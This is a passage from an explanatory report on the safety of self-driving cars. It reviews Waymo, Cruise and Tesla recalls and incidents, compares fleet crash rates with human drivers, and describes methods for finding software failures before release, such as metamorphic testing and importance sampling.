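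Two recalls in 2026 involved much larger hazards. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Perception had worked, so the fault lay in the decision to keep driving. While developing a permanent remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

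The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says that the system put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

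Drivers know that a row of cones closes a lane even when the gaps are wide enough for a car. In Gerstenecker and colleagues' simulations, PlanT 2.0 had learned to associate cones with a particular swerve, and Waymo's system may also have learned only part of what cones mean. But an engineer could equally have set the wrong priority between two hazards, and it is not clear from Waymo's report which happened.

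### Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off, because some may have to cross the road. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October.

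The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by late November, and Atlanta's had reported six. Videos from Atlanta show cars crossing a double yellow line to pass the buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In one Austin case, a car passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). No car hit anyone in these incidents.

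Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars slowed or stopped for school buses but then set off again while a bus's lights were flashing or its arm was out. The system has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the system sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

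A self-driving car passed children because its software wrongly predicted that a school bus with its stop arm out was waiting for the car to move. No competent driver would make that mistake. The failure came from combining better prediction with making way for buses, both normally desirable, so a test of either alone could have missed it.

Engineers had designed the feature for priority vehicles. The new predictions probably came from a trained network, since Waymo says its system uses one to predict movement, but Waymo has not said what in the scene led to the wrong prediction. It could have been the position of the car in front of the bus, a small movement of the bus, or something no person would notice.

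Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that their cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that prevented the system from putting the priority-vehicle feature ahead of staying stopped for a school bus.

There are reasons to doubt that this fault explains all the cases. Waymo linked it to 12 traffic citations, but Austin alone had documented 19 incidents. Not every incident leads to a citation, however. Atlanta's district has counted six cases since May, and the new predictions cannot explain any that happened before their release. In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) reports that Austin recorded five incidents in November after an earlier Waymo update, though some of those cars may not have received it yet. But CBS News' *Waymo recalls more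 than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a twentieth case after Waymo said it had finished the repairs, and Education Week (2026) puts the total at 23 by late January.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked the company on 24 November whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours.

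On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

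If that is correct, later updates may have worked where the first did not. But the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of how often the cars waited for a stopped bus. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that record violations, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the car. The same problem could go undetected in a city without such cameras.

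Koopman expects systems built on end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which means something different from one on a post. He stresses that nobody outside the company knows whether this caused the fault at Waymo. He also argues that Waymo has a problem either way. Either the fault had existed for a long time and the company had missed it or not acted on it, or new software had introduced it. In the second case, millions of safe miles with the old software were a poor guide to how the new version would behave near a school bus.

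### A remote worker's wrong answer

One incident after the recall had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the adjacent lane.

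The car sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth driver overtook it and passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus. The driver behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five with human drivers.

The wrong answer was a human error, but Waymo had designed a system in which that answer could release a car that had already stopped correctly. Remote workers are meant to help when the software is uncertain, but here the worker's answer undid a safe action. The NTSB has not explained why the worker gave that answer, or said whether the lights were clearly visible on the screen.

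It is also unclear what prompted the car's question. Shepardson attributes it to the passing cars, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the system may have taken the other drivers' behaviour as a sign that the bus did not require a stop. Unlike the shimmer on a bicycle's spokes, people also follow this cue, sometimes wrongly.

### A child between stopped cars in Santa Monica

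Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and run across the road in front of that car and behind a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), within the 25 mph limit. It braked but still hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its path. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. These facts come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) and are also preliminary.

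Waymo says that the car detected her immediately and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. Nothing in either account suggests that the system misclassified her or relied on a strange cue. The remaining question is whether the car should have been going slower before she appeared. It was half past eight in the morning, children were arriving, and the stopped cars hid anyone who stepped out between them, so a careful driver might already have slowed down. Waymo argues that an attentive human would have hit the girl harder, but that estimate assumes a particular approach speed.

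A slightly lower speed could have prevented the crash. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. On Waymo's figures, in miles per hour, that fall was at least 17² − 6² = 253. The limit had been 15 mph until about 12 metres before the crash site. A car still travelling at 15 mph would have needed a fall of only 15² = 225 to stop, so it would have stopped just short of the child, assuming that it braked equally hard from the same place. The system may have been better at reacting to a child than at expecting one. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January.

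### Stopping when other drivers would go

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and groups of Waymo cars stood still at junctions. Thubron, in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, explains that the cars treated each dark signal as a four-way stop. This is the standard procedure, but the cars did not manage to carry it out.

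Brown and his colleagues had already observed robotaxis hesitating at ordinary four-way stops. A darkened junction on a big road is harder, because several lanes of drivers have to negotiate at once. The cars may have failed to set off because they missed other drivers' signals, followed a cautious rule or were waiting for delayed remote assistance, and the event does not favour any one of these explanations.

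Cruise's recall of August 2024 provides more direct evidence of unnecessary stops. It covered 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly when another road user was following closely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise says that the sensors could become less precise when something was very close behind, or that the system could respond wrongly to a supposed risk ahead, unrelated to the follower. Human eyes don't have the sensor problem. The wrong response is phantom braking, and Cruise did not identify what the system had treated as a risk.

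### Federal inquiries into Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Its incidents are harder to interpret than a driverless car's because each one also involves a driver who did not intervene in time.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in which the cameras did not detect hazards in conditions such as fog and the software failed to alert the driver quickly. Tesla says newer software would have prevented three of the nine.

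People can also miss a car in fog, but they usually notice that they cannot see and slow down. A system that treated an unclear image as an empty road and drove on would be making a less human mistake. The public evidence cannot establish whether this happened, because nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page contain redactions or Tesla's requests for them, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

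In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that by December the inquiry included 62 complaints and covered 2.9 million vehicles. Many of the drivers said they had received no warning. A car might run a red light because it misread the signal, responded to the light for another lane or followed the car ahead, and investigators cannot tell which from a driver's complaint alone.

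Tesla also runs driverless robotaxis. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed speed limits in school zones. The evidence is slight, consisting of three videos and four listed incidents with no reported crashes. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* (2026) notes that this is not yet a formal investigation and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open one. Another inquiry from September concerns how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) describes it as an audit of technical data, so it provides no evidence of how the car drives.

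### Accident modes and the evidence for unusual cues

The strongest evidence that a car relied on a non-human-like cue would come from changing the cue and finding that the car then behaved differently, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did with simulated cones. None of the official accounts reports such a test, so the table uses three lower grades. "Moderate" means the official account names something the system relied on, or a judgement it made, that would be strange in a competent driver. "Weak" means an unusual cue is possible but other explanations are at least as good. "None" means the known facts do not suggest one. The table omits Tesla's cases because too little is public to assign them to a mode.

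| Accident mode | Case | Support for a non-human-like cue |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of an unusual object | Cruise and the articulated bus | Moderate: the supposed movement of a hidden section outweighed the slowing section in view |
| Wrong prediction of an unusual object | Waymo and the towed pickup | Moderate: the pickup's angle misled the prediction despite the visible tow truck |
| Misclassification | Waymo and the utility pole | Moderate: the system gave a solid, visible pole a low damage score |
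| Misclassification | Uber in Tempe | Weak: the labels were unstable, but design decisions and an inattentive operator explain much of the crash |
| Missed social signal | School buses, autumn 2025 | Weak: new predictions activated the wrong feature, for reasons Waymo has not given |
| Missed social signal | Waymo in construction zones | Weak: the system may have misunderstood cones and signs or given them too little priority |
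| Unexpected stop | Cruise's braking recall | Weak: the system responded to risks that did not exist, but Cruise did not identify the trigger |
| Wrong response after impact | Cruise and the dragged pedestrian | Weak: a fixed rule could have failed in the same way |
| Unexpected stop | Waymo at dark traffic lights | None: the cars applied the correct rule and then did not move |
| Missed social signal | School bus, 12 January 2026 | None: the car stopped, and a person gave the wrong answer |
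| Missed social signal | Waymo in Santa Monica | None: the car detected the child but may not have anticipated her |

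## What crash statistics from whole fleets show

An investigation can explain one incident, but comparing a fleet with human drivers requires a crash rate, which researchers calculate by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven. American operators must report crashes to NHTSA but do not have to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of what researchers know about crash rates concerns Waymo.

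### Waymo's own comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
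|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count of three could easily have been higher or lower by chance, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. For the roughly 182 crashes with any injury, the same calculation gives a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent. These intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the human benchmark.

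The human benchmark depends on several decisions. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. It raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, since an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but leaves the other two rates unadjusted. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police reports covered 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's total includes every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with 3.3, and using 1.9 would make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

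Waymo's staff published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures come from the company itself. Waymo also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than the average driver. Compared with people driving recent cars, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so better vehicles can explain only a small part of the difference.

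### An independent comparison

The most thorough independent study is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding damage to expensive sensors. Only 22 per cent met this standard, even with doubtful cases included.

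Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68 per cent (95 per cent interval 60 to 75) lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was below the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

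In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's lead over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. The IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, partly because it gives more weight to dense districts and adjusts for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate there, 0.67, is 90 per cent below its benchmark but only 47 per cent below the IIHS one. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its 0.67 includes injuries so slight that most people would not call the police. The robotaxis do better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of their lead is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

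### Cruise, Tesla and Chinese fleets

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can tell how often the other American operators' cars crash without mileage from those companies. The crash reports do suggest that fleets differ. Teoh and colleagues considered 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. They caution that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies.

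In July 2026, Electrek reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles, apparently for Tesla's robotaxis. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would have about 1.5 police-reportable crashes in that distance. It would have none about one time in five, so even a record of no crashes would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers.

Chinese fleets, such as Baidu's Apollo Go, don't file American crash reports, so none of these comparisons covers them. Their streets, traffic and reporting rules differ too much from American ones for Waymo's results to serve as an estimate of their crash rates.

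### Which crashes remain

A breakdown by crash type shows more about how a fleet differs from human drivers than the overall crash rate does. The table uses Waymo's figures for crashes with any injury over 271.3 million miles. The shares are percentages of all such crashes, including types not listed.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Human share | Waymo share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
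| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 39% | 8% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 17% | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 7% | 1% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 6% | 5% |

Waymo's cars have about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers. These crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with only a sixth of human drivers', because Waymo's rates for other types of crash are much further below human rates. A news report that half of all robotaxi crashes are rear-end collisions could therefore be correct but wrongly suggest that robotaxis have more of them per mile than human drivers do.

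In most rear-end crashes involving a robotaxi, the robotaxi is in front. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars had hit another vehicle twice and been hit 13 times. They hit other vehicles at a rate 91 per cent below the human rate. They were hit at a rate 40 per cent lower, but the interval for that figure runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. In the earlier study of 56.7 million miles, ScienceBlog reports, Waymo's cars were slightly more likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind in Phoenix.

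This type of crash may have fallen least because sudden braking gives the driver behind less time to react. But even a perfect driver can be hit from behind while waiting at a red light, and Waymo can reduce its own cars' errors more easily than other drivers' inattention. The statistics do not distinguish between these explanations, but unexpected braking probably does not cause enough collisions for Waymo's cars to be hit far more often than other cars.

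*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, compares the mix of crash types in 828 self-driving car incidents from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of human drivers' crashes. This method doesn't require mileage, so it can include operators that don't publish it. It can't show who crashes more often, but it can show which types of crash are unusually common or rare among self-driving cars. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes, and for single-vehicle crashes the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

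Jang compared how often a car hits the one ahead in rear-end crashes with how often it is hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one vehicle in each role. For driverless cars it was 0.12 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23), so they hit another car about once for every eight times they were hit. If driverless cars provoke rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, this ratio makes them look safer than they are. Jang checked for this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars. However, a car that brakes hard may still be moving when it is hit, so this check cannot rule out abrupt braking.

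Other crash types give a clearer sign of unusual behaviour. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, driverless cars were stationary in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. In crashes between vehicles crossing paths at a junction, the figures were 20 and 0.4 per cent. These figures fit accounts of robotaxis stopping where drivers expect them to keep moving, but the cars may also have stopped to avoid a crash and been hit anyway. The crash type alone doesn't show which happened.

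Jang used a large language model to identify crash types from the operators' written accounts, and it was right only 74 per cent of the time. Its classifications also tended to follow the operator's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end ratio. The finding about turns depends more on the model, because NHTSA's data have no separate field to confirm it. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, classified 1,493 crashes for NHTSA from the same federal reports up to June 2025, and Teoh and colleagues describe the crash types as consistent with their own.

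### Turning, dusk and darkness

An older study pointed to weaknesses in some of these situations. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents of automated vehicles with 35,113 accidents of human drivers in California, using a matched case-control design to compare accidents that happened under similar conditions. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles were less likely than human drivers to have an accident in most situations, but their odds of an accident were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

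The study combined self-driving cars with driver-assistance systems, so its results do not describe a driverless fleet. Given newer data, a general weakness in turning is unlikely. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions are 96 per cent below its benchmark, and Teoh and colleagues found 61 per cent fewer side-on and angled crashes. Jang cautions that the older study measured something different, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

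The older finding about dusk remains open, because Teoh and colleagues counted dawn and dusk as light. They found that 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers'. Multiplying these shares by the overall crash rates gives about 0.5 crashes in the dark for every million miles Waymo drives, day and night, and 1.1 for human drivers. Electrek finds Waymo's larger share interesting because lidar and radar don't need visible light, but robotaxis may also do more of their driving at night, and mileage by time of day isn't available for either group.

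Early results need care because they can be based on only a few crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate was based on three crashes and its uncertainty interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. With more than five times as many miles, Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians than human drivers.

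### Fewer crashes and new kinds of error

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still make mistakes that no competent driver would. The table gives invented crash counts per 10 million miles.

| Cause | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| The driver is drunk, distracted or speeding | 25 | 0 |
| Someone else hits the car | 13 | 8 |
| An attentive driver could also have misjudged it | 2 | 2 |
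| The car drives into something a person would obviously avoid | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 12 |

The robotaxis have 70 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, close to the 68 per cent in the IIHS study, but a sixth of their crashes are of a kind that people don't have. If new software raised these from two to four, the total would rise from 12 to 14, still 65 per cent below the human total. Someone who followed only the total could easily miss the change.

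Crash statistics don't separate such errors from other causes. A robotaxi that hits a pole because its software classified the pole as harmless is counted in the same category as a drunk driver who hits one. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72, so its record in this category looks excellent whatever caused those two. The rates also leave out the incidents in Austin and Atlanta, where cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, because these weren't crashes.

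### Whether the comparison is fair

Waymo's benchmark comes from human drivers in the same cities, so neither side has the advantage of better weather. Rain can't explain much either, since only 5 per cent of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. But critics object that Waymo chose its cities, which have little snow, and the figures provide no evidence about driving in a snowy city and, so far, little about freeways.

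Remote workers also help the cars. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of its design and that its audited programme follows industry practice. The combined record of cars and workers matters to passengers, but it is weaker evidence of how well the software generalises, because workers may have resolved some of the strangest scenes before they could become crashes.

If people leave crashes unreported, the human benchmark is too low and human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo corrects for this, but its correction could be too large because it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Without any correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

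Empty cars are a more serious complication, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside who could be injured. Jang calculates that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

Company authorship is less of a concern since the IIHS study, and Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat its calculations. But Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's mileage data and the operators' own accounts. Some of the team had also worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons. The team stresses that a fleet is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than humans do, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

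### How many miles without a death

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that its cars have not driven enough miles to give a meaningful result.

The rule of three gives the number of miles needed. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is exp(−λ*n*). The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

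exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one death per 100 million miles. If one death occurs, it has to drive about 474 million miles.

The operators in the IIHS study reported no fatal crashes. For Waymo's 50 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human-driven vehicles in the same areas were involved in 2.2 per 100 million miles, so the absence of fatal crashes did not show that Waymo's rate was lower.

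Software changes make it harder to show from deaths alone that the cars are safe. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, so they take almost a year and a half to drive 300 million miles. If each version were replaced after four weeks, it would have driven only about 16 million miles. Even without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, at least 13 times the American rate, which is too high to show that the version is safe.

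Changes in safety show up sooner in less severe crashes. In 16 million miles, human drivers would have about 60 crashes with an injury, while Waymo at its usual rate would have about 11. Within a month, these counts would reveal a version that drove as badly as the average person, but not one that added a single strange and dangerous error every 16 million miles.

Waymo combines all its software versions in one crash figure. It defends this by saying that researchers have long combined data on emergency braking systems from different manufacturers, and that it tests each new version before release. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but the school bus fault showed that a new version can behave differently from earlier ones.

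### Errors shared by every car

The rule of three also assumes that deaths occur independently, but cars that run the same software may fail together. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers pass some badly marked roadworks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of driving into them. On average one driver does, and it is very rare for more than five to do so. Now suppose that 1,000 robotaxis pass instead, with a one-in-1,000 chance that their shared software misreads the roadworks. The average is still one car per site, but it comes from all 1,000 cars making the mistake at about one such site in 1,000.

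A good safety record is weaker evidence when all the cars in a fleet can make the same error. If each rare condition that caused any deaths caused five, 300 million miles without a death would limit such conditions to one per 100 million miles, but deaths only to five per 100 million miles. Most of the miles also repeat familiar situations, so a large total may include few independent chances for a shared error to appear.

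The example is extreme, because real cars reach the same place at different times, from different angles and in different traffic. Human errors are not fully independent either, since fog or a badly designed junction can mislead many drivers. An operator can also suspend or update the whole fleet, which helps when failures are spread over weeks and the operator notices them. It helps less when one event affects many cars at once, as the power cut in San Francisco did.

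## Searching for failures before release

A fault shared by a whole fleet may cause several crashes before anyone notices it in the statistics, so developers look for such faults before releasing new software. Ordinary test driving finds them slowly. Developers can instead alter scenes, search a simulator for dangerous ones, or look for moments when the software would have acted differently from a person.

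### Changing what a driver would ignore

Roelofs and colleagues used an invariance test, which software engineers also call a metamorphic test, when they deleted irrelevant road users and checked that the forecast stayed the same. The tester doesn't need to know the ideal plan. For example, a car's speed as it approaches a crossing should not depend on the colour of a parked van, and a tester can check this even though the right speed is hard to specify exactly.

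Suppose that a car is 30 metres from a zebra crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second. A woman in a grey coat is walking across, and the car plans to brake steadily and stop 3 metres before the crossing. Three seconds into this plan, its speed would be 4.4 metres per second. A specification for the scene could look like this:

| Change to the scene | What a driver would do | Required speed after three seconds |
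|---|---|---|
| The grey coat becomes striped | Brake as before | 3.9 to 4.9 m/s |
| A parked van changes from white to red | Brake as before | 3.9 to 4.9 m/s |
| A bus shelter has a different poster | Brake as before | 3.9 to 4.9 m/s |
| A man with a pram replaces the woman | Brake at least as hard | At most 4.9 m/s |
| Nobody is on or near the crossing | Keep going | At least 9 m/s |

The specification would also limit how far the path may move sideways, for example to 0.2 metres when only the coat, van or poster changes. The tester first runs the unaltered scene many times, because some systems produce slightly different plans from the same input. If the speed varies by 0.3 metres per second across these runs, a tolerance of 0.1 would lead to false alarms. The tester then makes one change at a time and reruns the system after each. Changes that are harmless alone may matter together, as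 Rahimi and colleagues found with groups of pedestrians, so each combination needs its own judgement about what a driver would do.

Writing such specifications by hand is slow. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 110 German and Californian traffic rules into tests. In one test, the program added a red light at a junction, and the car was supposed to slow down. The program chose recordings, edited the images and generated short videos. Six small driving networks then predicted speed and steering, and they broke the rules in 9 to 28 per cent of tests, depending on the network and the region.

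Fewer than half of the generated tests were valid, mainly because the image editor had not made the intended change. Fifteen licensed drivers then judged 118 valid tests and agreed with the program's verdict in 66 per cent of cases. In about a third of the violations the program reported, the drivers thought the car had behaved reasonably. One such test required the car to slow down for added snow, but the drivers thought its speed was safe. The program also missed faults. One network slowed for an added red light and passed the test, although the drivers expected it to stop.

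Another weakness was that Liang and colleagues based the tolerance on how much the six networks' predictions varied, which does not show how large a change would be safe. The networks were also simple research models, so the violation rates do not apply to commercial cars.

### Changing what a driver must notice

In a reverse test, such as removing the woman from the crossing, the plan has to change for the planner to pass. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edit the front camera image, for example by turning a green traffic light red or adding a pedestrian. They then rerun the planner with its other inputs fixed, so any difference in the plan comes from the edited image.

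*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a reverse test for models that write down their reasons. The researchers remove the object that the model gave as its reason, then let the model produce a new reason and a new plan. If the model no longer mentions a removed pedestrian but still brakes just as hard, the pedestrian was probably not the reason it braked. The researchers judge the size of a change in the plan by comparing it with the change caused by blanking the cameras. A successful removal leaves a complete street, without the hole that Oh and Lee's masks left in the picture.

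Both experiments keep the car's past movement the same, so a planner may simply continue braking that has already begun. A test of whether the planner responds to her should therefore begin before the car starts braking.

These tests also depend on good image editing. *SparseWAM* (2026) uses 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes: removing the vehicle ahead, adding a pedestrian, turning day to night, and adding heavy rain. It warns that an editor can fail silently, for example by leaving part of the vehicle visible or altering the road. In *TrafficImag* (2026), which uses scenes from roadside cameras, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0 per cent of vehicle removals and 76.7 per cent of insertions. Insertion is harder because the new vehicle's size, direction, lighting and contact with the road must fit the scene.

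At those rates, 400 attempts would produce about 40 failed removals and 93 failed insertions. If the planner brakes for a half-erased car, the tester may wrongly conclude that the planner failed to respond to the removal, so someone has to check the pictures before attributing a failure to the planner.

*Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) changed the identity of objects in generated street scenes but kept the layout, so the original path was still correct. The planners did substantially worse on the edited scenes than on generated scenes without the edits, so the artificial look of the images cannot be the whole cause of the drop.

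A tester can also let a program choose the changes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes one such program, Decictor, which makes small changes that don't alter the best path and looks for cases where the car no longer follows it.

### Making rare dangers common

By the rule of three, a simulator that presented dangerous scenes as rarely as real roads do would need hundreds of millions of miles to show that deaths are rare. A directed search presents dangerous scenes more often. Importance sampling corrects for this, so the tester can still estimate how often the car would fail in normal traffic.

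Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a scene *x* on real roads and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails in the scene and 0 if it does not. The tester draws *n* scenes from *q* and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 encounters. The car under test crashes in 5 per cent of these cut-ins and in no other encounters, so its true crash rate is 5 per million encounters. If the simulator generates cut-ins at 1,000 times their normal frequency, 10,000 tests include about 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester gives each crash a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, which is also 5 per million. At the normal frequency, the tester would need 10 million encounters to see 50 crashes.

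In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers to challenge the car under test. They removed uneventful moments from the training data, so the networks learned only from dangerous ones. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than in ordinary simulated traffic. They also tested a real car on a track, with simulated vehicles around it.

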